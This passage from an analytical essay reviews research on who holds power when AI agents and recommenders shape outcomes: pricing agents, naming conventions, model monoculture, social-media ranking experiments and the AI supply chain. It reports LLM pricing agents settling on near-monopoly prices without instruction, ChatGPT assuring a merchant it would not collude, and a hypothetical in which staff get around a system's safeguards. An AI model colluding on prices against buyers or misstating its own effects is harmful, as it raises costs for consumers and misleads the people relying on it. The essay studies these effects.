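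In these main experiments, both firms used the same model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested four-firm markets using various combinations of cheap models from four companies. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Firms using GPT captured none of it, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and never settled. Markets with a mixture of models were not significantly less collusive overall than markets with one.

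In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices and did the most to push the others' prices up, but its rivals charged a few cents less and took its customers. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. An investigator who assumed that the top earner had caused the high prices would have blamed DeepSeek instead of Gemini.

### A preference that no agent showed alone

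High prices in a pricing experiment serve each agent's goal, but a convention may serve no one's goal better than the alternatives would. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, later published in *Science Advances*), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied how conventions form in populations of 24 agents that all ran on the same model. In each interaction, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent was given a record of its last five interactions but wasn't told that it belonged to a population.

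With each of the four models tested, the whole population came to use a single letter. With three of the models, this took no more than about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Since the letters were equally useful, each should have won about equally often, but some won far more than others. To test whether the models simply preferred certain letters, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two, Q and M, and asked agents with no memory to choose, 10,000 times for most models. Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, within the range of chance, and the other three models also showed no significant preference. Yet populations of each model favoured one of the two letters.

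The bias appeared once the agents had memories. By its third interaction, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M about 56% of the time. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, then Q when its partner played M, went back to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, the agent went back to Q only 45% of the time, though the two rates would have been equal without a bias. The more agents use M, the more often the others succeed with it, so a small imbalance grows until everyone uses M.

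In his essay, Baronchelli concludes that you could inspect every agent and miss the preference that ends up governing the group. That is true if you ask new agents which letter they prefer. But he and his colleagues traced the bias to how a single agent responds to particular histories, so a developer who knew where to look could in principle have found it without running a population. Running the population is easier, though, because the number of histories to check rises from 1,024 with two letters and five remembered interactions to ten billion with ten letters.

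Ashery and colleagues also measured how hard a convention is to overturn. Once a population had agreed on a letter, they added agents that always used the other one. The share of such agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population was using. The lowest figure came from populations of 48 agents, where one such agent was enough. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

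These thresholds affect whether a convention has a power holder. If one agent in 48 can overturn it, any owner who knows this can change what everyone does. If it takes two-thirds of the agents, only an owner who runs a very large share of them can. The figures probably don't carry over to something like refund terms, because sellers profit from store credit and would have a reason to hold out, whereas nobody minds whether the group says Q or M. The experiments also used models from 2023 and 2024, never mixed different models in one population, and paired agents at random, which real markets don't do.

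### Many agents, similar models

Even agents that never interact can impose a common outcome on people if they run on the same model. This is called monoculture: many actors rely on the same or similar models, so their errors and choices coincide. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan gave an early formal account in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same applicants, and each can rank them by its own judgement or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than that judgement. They proved that in some cases each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, even though the two would make better hires overall if both relied on their own judgement. The firms can therefore end up with a worse overall result that neither chose, because a second firm using the same ranking repeats the first one's mistakes,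 whereas independent judgement gives the applicants a second look.

When businesses share an AI model, more people can be rejected by all of them even if no single business rejects more people than before. Suppose that three shops each use an agent that wrongly flags 10% of honest refund claims as fraud. If the agents' errors are independent, an honest buyer who makes a claim at each shop has a one in a thousand chance of being flagged by all three. If the shops use the same model and it makes the same errors each time, the chance is one in ten.

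Models from different companies can give similar answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 such requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. The average similarity in meaning between answers from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

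Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with those of pairs of answers chosen at random from all the requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will always look fairly similar, because they share a topic and a format. Even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. Neither team collected answers from people, who may also tend to compare time to a river.

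Models that produce similar metaphors don't necessarily bargain alike. Lee's four models came from different companies, and their prices captured anywhere from none to most of a monopoly's extra profit. In the shopping market, monoculture is more likely to come from thousands of shops picking the same popular model. The supplier of that model would then be an obvious candidate for the power holder.

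### Who gains without anyone arranging it

Terms that nobody chose can still favour some people over others. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which 69 employees had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. The agents negotiated 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without human involvement. Anthropic also ran three simulated versions, and in two of the four runs each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

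Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't seem to notice. The average fairness rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them.

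In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to its prices. The study measured whether one person could do better than others by giving different instructions. Fish and colleagues found that wording mattered a lot, but they measured how high prices went in a whole market when both sellers used the same wording. Project Deal's participants could not easily have fixed their disadvantage, even if they had noticed it. Anthropic could have, since it assigned the models. In an ordinary market, who gets the better agent would probably depend on what people can afford.

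In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked language models to choose between comparable options, such as consumer products or academic papers, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to favour the option with the model-written description, and did so more than human judges. A reanalysis of their data, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no sign that models favour their own writing over that of other models. This makes it less likely that the bias is a company's way of promoting its product. If shoppers use models to choose products, a shopkeeper who writes her own listings may lose sales to competitors who use any model to write theirs.

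Companies could also learn to exploit such biases without agreeing to do so. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learn complementary strategies that exploit shopping agents' biases at the buyers' expense.

### From simulated markets to real ones

Simulated markets can prove that an outcome is possible. In these experiments, sellers' programs kept prices high without communicating or being instructed to cooperate, which one could reasonably have doubted beforehand. Researchers can also rerun a simulated market with one thing changed, which no regulator can do with a real one.

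These pricing experiments are weak evidence of how common an outcome is, because the number of sellers is fixed, no newcomer can enter with a lower price, and a formula stands in for the buyers. The outcome also depends on how the programs are designed. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that programs which learn only from the prices they actually charge can keep prices near the monopoly level, while programs that also estimate what other prices would have earned tend to price competitively.

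The most informative field study concerns German petrol stations. As Lee summarises it, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. If the software only helped stations predict demand, adopting it should have raised a station's margins even when its competitor hadn't adopted it. The pattern fits better with the two stations' programs adapting to each other. But firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so it's hard to tell whether the programs learned to keep prices high or whether someone designed them to.

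Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is suggestive, but better forecasting could also explain it, and so could a tendency for firms with growing markups to invest in AI. But Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, notes findings that landlords' pricing algorithms can make rents respond faster to the market, which can lower rents in a downturn.

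Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted generative AI tools for pricing. There is still little evidence, however, that rival businesses' language-model agents push up real prices. Project Deal involved real goods and money, but the traders were colleagues at one company, each with $100 to spend.

### Does someone choose the terms after all?

Baronchelli treats the pricing and naming experiments as evidence that terms can prevail without an author, in Hobbes's sense, even when every deal behind them has an author. A natural reply is that people chose everything that went into these outcomes. Someone wrote the prompts, and Fish and colleagues showed that a few words in a prompt can move a market close to monopoly profits. Someone picked the models, and in Lee's markets that choice could change the share of the monopoly's extra profit that sellers captured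 from 79% to none. Someone also set the rules, which let every seller in the pricing experiments see its rivals' past prices and rewarded agents in the naming game for matching.

The reply is right about the causes, but choosing a cause is different from choosing its result. Whoever picked the multiplier 1.270589 did not pick a price of $23 million. Fish and colleagues imagine a careful merchant who asks ChatGPT whether using it would lead her to collude with other sellers. When they asked it this in October 2024, ChatGPT assured them that it would not. Several merchants could get that answer, use the model in good faith, and still end up with high prices. *Learning to Charge More* notes that the law generally permits this, because collusion in the legal sense requires an agreement.

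Baronchelli is probably right that some terms have no author, but someone who didn't write them may still have the power to change them. A marketplace might be able to lower prices by hiding each seller's prices from the other sellers' agents, whether or not it foresaw that showing them would push prices up. And once a seller has read that a certain instruction tends to raise prices across a market, keeping it is at least partly a choice about those prices.

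The reply is weakest in large markets. In Fish and colleagues' main experiment, both sellers had the same instructions, so the results don't show what one seller could achieve by rewriting its own. Among ten thousand sellers, one seller's new prompt would presumably have very little effect, while a change to the marketplace's rules or to a popular model could affect everyone. Researchers could test this by letting a large simulated market settle, then changing one seller's prompt, one marketplace rule, or the model behind a tenth of the agents, and recording which changes move the price. Of these experiments, the naming game with committed minorities comes closest to such a test. The committed group needed to change the convention ranged from a single agent to two-thirds of the population.

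## Who shapes what people see on a recommender platform?

On social media, researchers can change part of an ecosystem and see how real people respond. Platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) use recommenders, programs that choose which videos or posts to show each user and in what order. The company that owns a recommender is the obvious candidate for the power holder, but what people see also depends on what creators make, which accounts users follow and what advertisers pay for, and each of these affects the others.

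### How creators adapt to the ranking

Many recommenders rank posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Platforms that sell advertising have a reason to rank this way, because advertisers pay for attention.

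Users choose from the posts that creators have made and the recommender shows. Their clicks train the recommender to make its next predictions. Creators notice which of their posts reach many people and make more like them.

This loop can turn a slight preference into a large reward. Suppose a creator makes both calm and angry videos about local politics, and viewers click on 10% of the calm ones and 12% of the angry ones. The recommender puts the video with the higher click rate near the top of people's feeds, where 1,000 people see it, and the other further down, where 100 people do. The angry video gets 120 clicks and the calm one gets 10. A creator who depends on views for her income then has good reason to stop making calm videos. A year later, viewers who would have liked a calm video can hardly find one. Some of them click on an angry one instead, and the recommender counts those clicks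 as evidence of what they like.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) argues that platforms should model the whole system of users and creators instead of treating each recommendation as a separate problem. In its simplest model, each user and each creator's content is a point in a space, and users prefer content closer to them. If the content never changed, the platform could serve everyone best by showing each user the closest item, and no user's recommendation would affect anyone else.

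Recommending each user's favourite creator can leave some users worse off once creators respond. Boutilier and colleagues give an example with two creators and eight users, five of them closer to the first creator and three closer to the second. A creator who gets fewer than four users leaves the platform. If the recommender gives all eight users their favourite, the second creator leaves, and her three users are left with content they like much less. This can happen without anyone at the platform deciding that she should go, but the platform could have kept her by sending her one of the first creator's users who likes both creators almost equally.

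Boutilier and colleagues also imagine an "omnipotent" recommender that could move any creator to any point in the space, and would choose the positions that suited users best overall. Real platforms can't do this, because creators have their own skills, interests and costs. A platform can encourage creators to move by changing what it rewards, or by telling them what audiences want, which it usually knows far better than they do. The researchers think few if any large platforms optimise for the whole ecosystem in this way. A platform can therefore greatly influence what creators make without having planned it.

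### What would people have watched anyway?

Counting clicks on recommendations overstates a recommender's effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks up winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Studies that counted clicks attributed roughly 10% to 30% of sites' activity and revenue to recommenders, but the true share may be much lower.

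In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) compared people's real viewing histories with what the recommender would have chosen. They drew 125 histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos as the real person. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations, one choosing the top sidebar video, one a random sidebar video, and one a random homepage video.

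On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The baseline gap ranged from 0.016 for random sidebar videos to 0.047 for the homepage, on a partisanship score with a standard deviation of 0.08. The gap was small for people who watched centrist channels and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist person had watched. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

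This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pushing far-right viewers towards more extreme videos in early 2023. It is weaker evidence that their viewing came from their own preferences, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude. They measure preference as the gap between what a person watched and what the recommender would have chosen, but that person may have been following YouTube's recommendations for years. The videos also came from creators who had been competing for views under YouTube's ranking. And the findings don't cover the period before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, which the company said cut the time people spent watching "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%.

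### What ranking for engagement selects

Milli and colleagues asked whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted. In February 2023, for each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and were more partisan and hostile to the other side (by 0.24 each). Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (by 0.17). Users wanted to see the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the recent ones overall, but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18), even though Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

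Users' clicks had trained the algorithm to select tweets they said they didn't want. Twitter chose to rank by engagement but could have asked people what they valued. Milli and colleagues tried this, re-ranking the same tweets by users' answers. Anger and hostility fell, but mostly because the new ranking removed tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Users may therefore share some responsibility for a divided feed even when a platform gives them what they ask for.

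### Changing the feed to change opinions

A hostile tweet may annoy someone briefly without changing their politics. During the 2020 US election campaign, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test for more lasting effects. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

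A related experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. It found no measurable effect on eight preregistered measures, including belief in false claims and hostility towards the other party (affective polarization). Other experiments in the series that reduced reshared posts or removed political advertisements also left attitudes unchanged.

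Researchers later found a way to re-rank feeds without a platform's help. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign to install a browser extension. A language model scored every political post in their feeds for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds.

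Compared with a control group, people who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in hostility between parties in the United States. They took the final measurements the day after the experiment ended, so the study doesn't show how long the effects lasted.

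In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension for about six months on Facebook, X and Reddit. They assigned 9,386 people to either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and one added news from credible sources. On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The study's index of polarization fell by only 0.027 standard deviations, and news knowledge and well-being did not change.

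Both experiments bear on who holds power because they changed little besides the ranking. The platforms could have made the same changes, possibly without losing much of users' time. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people with alternative feeds spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook but 0.32 minutes more on X.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study of whether a platform can undo its influence. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

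Switching the algorithm on shifted people's views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Hostility between parties did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these views.

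Gauthier and colleagues found a plausible reason for the difference. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and far fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, and they still follow those accounts if they turn it off. In a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 60% higher for these people than for people who had never switched.

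This would also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes at Meta, since they too switched an algorithm off. But the people in Gauthier and colleagues' study had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those who had chosen a chronological feed may respond differently to new content. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but could not rule this out.

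### Division without a ranking algorithm

If users create much of the pattern themselves, some of it should appear on a platform with no ranking algorithm. No large platform is likely to test this, so *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a small one with 500 users. A language model played each user from a biography based on a respondent to a survey of American voters. Over 10,000 steps, users wrote posts about news headlines, reposted each other's posts and decided whom to follow.

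The users soon sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this by subtracting the number of same-party links from the number of cross-party links and dividing by the total. The result averaged −0.84 over five runs, which means about 92% of links joined users of the same party. A tenth of the users had 75% to 80% of the followers. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers, though the correlation was only 0.11 and almost vanished in one run.

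In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, half of each user's feed came from accounts the user didn't follow, and the simulation favoured posts that others had often reposted. Their description of it as a platform without recommendation algorithms therefore isn't quite right. A version that showed that half in chronological order is a better test. Partisan sorting was no weaker in that version, so it didn't depend on the ranking. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and 1 when one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51, so the ranking seems to have produced much of the inequality in attention. The link between partisanship and influence grew stronger under the chronological feed.

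They tried five other changes, including hiding follower counts and promoting posts from the other party. Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning reduced sorting the most, but still left about 87% of links within parties. However, the ranking changes affected only the half of the feed that came from strangers. A real platform could also re-rank posts from accounts that people follow, so this experiment can't show that sorting is beyond a platform's control.

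It is also unclear whether language models follow accounts for the same reasons people do. They have learned from text that includes a lot of social media, and may exaggerate how partisans behave. Simulations are probably more reliable for comparing designs than for explaining where division comes from. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) had 13,835 simulated users read real posts from X. Moving verified news up the feed increased engagement with it more than adding extra news did. The effects of adding news were in the same direction as those in a study of real people.

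### Why the results seem to clash

Some of these studies found that ranking changes people and others found that it doesn't, but they mostly measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, while the Meta experiments measured general attitudes weeks or months later. Gauthier and colleagues found that opinions on current events changed but feelings about the parties did not, so a study that measured only feelings about the parties would have found no effect.

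The size of the change to the feed also matters. Piccardi and colleagues cut one group's exposure to the most hostile posts by 91%. Facebook's chronological feed reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes may have pulled attitudes in opposite directions.

Six months of re-ranking by Stray and colleagues had about as large an effect as one week of re-ranking by Piccardi and colleagues. The two teams used different rankings and slightly different measures, but there is no sign that small effects build up into large ones over time.

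A chronological feed is also a poor stand-in for a world without algorithms, because its users follow accounts that a recommender may have suggested and read posts that creators wrote with a recommender in mind. Milli and colleagues point out that if Twitter's algorithm had led people to write angrier tweets, the chronological feed would contain more of them too, so comparing it with the algorithmic feed would understate the algorithm's effect.

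The field experiments are also limited because they changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left the rest of the platform as it was. In the example of the local politics videos, researchers could give some viewers a feed that put calm videos first. But the creator has stopped making calm videos because everyone else's feed still rewards angry ones, so the new feed has little to promote. The viewers' friends would also keep sharing the same things as before. Experiments on individual users cannot detect effects that appear only when everyone adjusts, which economists call "general equilibrium" effects.

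Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarization more if platforms adopted them, partly because creators would have a reason to make friendlier posts. They may be right, but creators could also learn to write posts that a language model scores as compassionate but readers find insincere. Only the platforms could run the experiment needed to find out, which would have to change the ranking for everyone in a country or language community, including creators, and follow them for a year or more. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create for society, but the published experiments do not measure a large part of that risk.

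### Who holds the power?

The company that runs a platform can change its ranking, so it holds the power that the ranking gives, whether or not it intended the results. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the platform. The tilt may therefore have begun as a by-product of ranking for engagement. But X can measure it, as outside academics did with a browser extension, and can correct it.

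The company has less control over effects that have already spread to users and creators. Switching off X's algorithm did not reverse the change in people's opinions or make them unfollow the activists they had found through it. The company could still influence these effects by showing those activists' posts less often or suggesting other accounts, but it can't make people return to their old opinions or bring back a creator who has given up. People can also go to other sites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research which found that closing Parler, a social network popular with the American right, made little difference to how much conspiratorial content its users consumed overall, because they found it elsewhere.

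Of the four cases, recommender platforms fit shared power, and the platform has by far the largest share. Users decide whom to follow, creators decide what to make, and advertisers' money gives the platform a reason to seek users' attention. A single viewer or small creator has very little effect on the overall pattern, whereas the platform can change what millions of people see within days. Part of the platform's share may also be hidden, since a company can change its algorithm without telling anyone, even while researchers are studying it.

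## Do the companies that supply AI hold the power after all?

Nobody owns a market of shopping agents the way one company owns the ranking on a recommender platform, but nearly every agent depends on a few companies for its model and the computers that run it. A sceptic could say that such a market only looks leaderless, because shops come and go while these suppliers decide what all of them can use, at what price and on what conditions. If so, investigators who searched ten thousand shops for a power holder should have examined the suppliers instead.

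### From chips to users

The AI supply chain has roughly six layers. Companies such as Nvidia design chips. Cloud companies such as Amazon buy the chips and rent out computing power, which developers such as OpenAI use to train and run models. Application builders turn the models into products, such as a shopping agent. Deployers, such as shops, adopt those products, and users interact with them. Google operates in most of these layers.

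Whoever controls a layer can withdraw something, charge more for it, or attach conditions to it:

| Layer | Can switch off | Can reprice | Can forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Future deliveries | New chips | Sales to certain buyers |
| Cloud | The computers it rents out | Computing time | Uses that its contracts rule out |
| Models | Access to the models it hosts | Each request to a model | Uses that its terms rule out, partly by training the model to refuse |
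| Applications | The shopping agent | Subscriptions or commissions | Any option the agent doesn't offer |
| Deployers | The shop's own agent | The shop's goods | Terms the shop won't accept |
| Users | Their own agents | Nothing, though they can shop elsewhere | Purchases above a limit they set |

Controls near the top of the table affect more people but are less precise. A chip company can refuse to supply a cloud company, but it cannot target refund terms specifically. A shop can change only its own refund terms, but it can do so in an afternoon.

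Control also depends on how much companies need each other. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that the balance of power favours the less dependent company. A small firm that builds a shopping agent on a large developer's model would lose its product if it lost access, while the developer would lose one customer among many. The developer can therefore offer a take-it-or-leave-it contract, and such contracts typically let it change, withdraw or cancel the service at will. A company that hosts its model keeps control of it after the sale, whereas software companies in the 1990s mostly sold copies on disks, which buyers could go on using.

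Companies can hold this kind of power over governments too. Lazar recalls that during the COVID-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps worked well on phones only if they used a Bluetooth protocol developed by Apple and Google. The companies chose a design that kept no central database of people's contacts, which protected privacy but meant that the apps could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar objects that two companies made this choice for everyone, when the public health authorities of democratic countries should have made it. He doesn't say whether the choice itself was wrong.

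### How concentrated is the supply?

The research group Epoch AI, in *Hyperscalers control most compute*, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5%, less than that of any one of the biggest American cloud companies.

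The general cloud market is almost as concentrated. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon had 28%, Microsoft 20% and Google 15%, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in the following quarter Google's share was three percentage points higher than a year before and Amazon's three points lower. Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. Customers can evidently switch providers, though many switch from one large provider to another.

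Model developers are harder to compare, but their use of computing power gives some indication. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. These shares may understate the developers' influence on a market like the shopping agents', because bargaining over refunds takes little computing power and thousands of shops could pick the same model.

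For the sceptic to be right, suppliers must be large and their customers must depend on them, but some of the biggest suppliers also depend heavily on their customers. Nvidia's four or five largest customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and Google and Amazon also make their own chips. Cutting these customers off would therefore be very costly for Nvidia. Developers have also reduced their dependence on single suppliers. Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2023 that OpenAI used only Microsoft's cloud, but it now also gets computing power from Oracle and CoreWeave.

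### What each company can see

A company may control part of the chain without knowing what happens in the rest of it. It generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but often nothing further. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the company's "accountability horizon". Even a home thermostat may rely on a national weather service, which relies on thermometers that belong to other organisations. The chain can also change from one use to the next. For example, if one company's software detects a face in a video, it might send the image to another company's software to identify the person.

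The horizon makes it hard to assess risks in advance. A developer doesn't know everything its customers will do with its model, and the customers don't know how the developer trained it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company knows or controls enough of both the training and the use to judge the risks reliably. They think supply chains are consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but say that typically no one company controls a whole chain.

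Engineers' working habits can narrow their view further. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. Programmers divide large systems into modules so that each programmer can work on one part without understanding the rest. Many interviewees thought about harm in the same way, as a real problem that belonged to someone else's part. One, who worked on general-purpose tools, compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to make gun barrels. Another, who built demonstrations of machine translation, expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought final responsibility lay with the client who put the service into use.

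A third interviewee led a team that made virtual-reality software for the defence industry. He preferred not to look closely at how customers used the software, and was glad that programme managers dealt with them, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work. But he worried that a supplier could harm his company, and compared depending on Facebook's headsets to building on sand. Interviews with 27 people can't show how common this attitude is, but they show how a company could have a great deal of control that none of its engineers thinks of using.

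Even the companies that make the most advanced models may not know what those models will do. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, point out that developers revise the models without publishing a schedule, and that each revision brings abilities and limitations the developers only weakly understand. A shop that tested its agent in March may have a rather different agent in April without having changed anything itself.

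Percy and d'Avila Garcez imagine an agency that buys a system for finding security threats in public communications. One company supplies the model, another provides access to it, and a third assembles the system. Over time, the agency's staff extend it to monitoring the whole population, discover prompts that make it infer people's political affiliations, and find ways around its safeguards. An auditor inside any one of these organisations might miss much of this. Percy and d'Avila Garcez would give each company duties for its own layer, such as watching for unusual patterns of use, and have independent auditors test the companies' claims. But the agency could end the monitoring at any time, whatever the companies knew, so control is less dispersed than information in this example.

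### Is "nobody is in control" an excuse?

Companies that supply or use AI systems stand to gain when people think of those systems as autonomous, because an owner may seem less responsible for a system that acted on its own.

The economist Dan Davies calls an arrangement that makes it impossible to hold anyone to account for a decision an "accountability sink". Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a note on his book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. Months later, a guest finds that her room isn't ready, and the clerk can offer her only a voucher. Her complaint never reaches the executive, who still holds the power but is hidden from her. Davies thinks a sink works by cutting off this kind of feedback, so that the people a decision affects cannot influence what the organisation does next.

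Davies also discusses a case in which there may have been no decision to trace. Fox News repeatedly broadcast false stories about Dominion's voting machines, but nobody there seems to have explicitly decided to lie. Staff understood that they had to keep the audience, and the stories followed from that. Similarly, a shop that tells its agent only to maximise profit could end up giving refunds in store credit without anyone deciding to refuse cash. Someone still set the target and could change it, so the lack of an explicit decision does not mean that nobody had power over the result.

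Vesa and Tienari's *Artificial intelligence and rationalized unaccountability* (2020) treats the problem as ideological. It argues that organisations come to desire intelligent agent programs because the programs seem to promise radical change. "Rationalized unaccountability" is the state in which power and control operate through algorithms. Vesa and Tienari call this a populism of elites, in contrast to the populism of the masses, which gets more attention.

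Good records do not necessarily make anyone answerable for a decision. *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* (Heilbrunn, 2026) describes a company that rejects a job applicant with the help of AI. The company can reconstruct every step, and the data scientist, the recruiter and the manager can each explain their own part, but none of them can answer for the whole decision. Heilbrunn says that organisations are replacing accountability with "auditability", the ability to show that everyone followed the procedure. However, the employer in his example could stop using the software tomorrow, so somebody can change how the company makes such decisions even though nobody can fully explain this one.

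The contracts that Cobbe and colleagues describe support the charge better than anything suppliers say about autonomy, because suppliers use them both to keep control over a service and to disclaim legal accountability for what happens through it. European data protection law distinguishes a "controller", who has the main responsibility for how an organisation uses personal data, from a "processor", who only follows the controller's instructions. AI providers typically claim to be processors, which makes a small shop that uses their system the controller, even though it cannot inspect or alter that system. The EU's top court looks at the facts as well as the contract, but someone has to bring a case or open an investigation first.

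Someone who says "it wasn't my decision" may be sincere. Widder and Nafus noticed that engineers often used the passive voice for choices they could have made differently, as when one said that "the data input was taken from official available sources". They thought the engineers were stating what they took to be facts, not making excuses. A company can also benefit from saying that it lacks control even when the claim is true. To test the claim, investigators would have to check what the company can change.

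### Blocking an outcome and directing it

Under Davies's proposed "fundamental law of accountability", people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This seems to support the sceptic, since a large supplier can stop almost anything its customers do. But the power to block an outcome requires only the ability to prevent it, while the power to direct it also requires the ability to choose among the alternatives.

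Suppose one cloud company runs the agents for half of the shops. It could switch them off, which would end store credit at those shops along with most of their sales. If it switched them back on, the agents would probably settle on store credit again. The company has great power over the shops, because it can threaten their businesses, but it does not yet have the power that keeps the refund rule in place.

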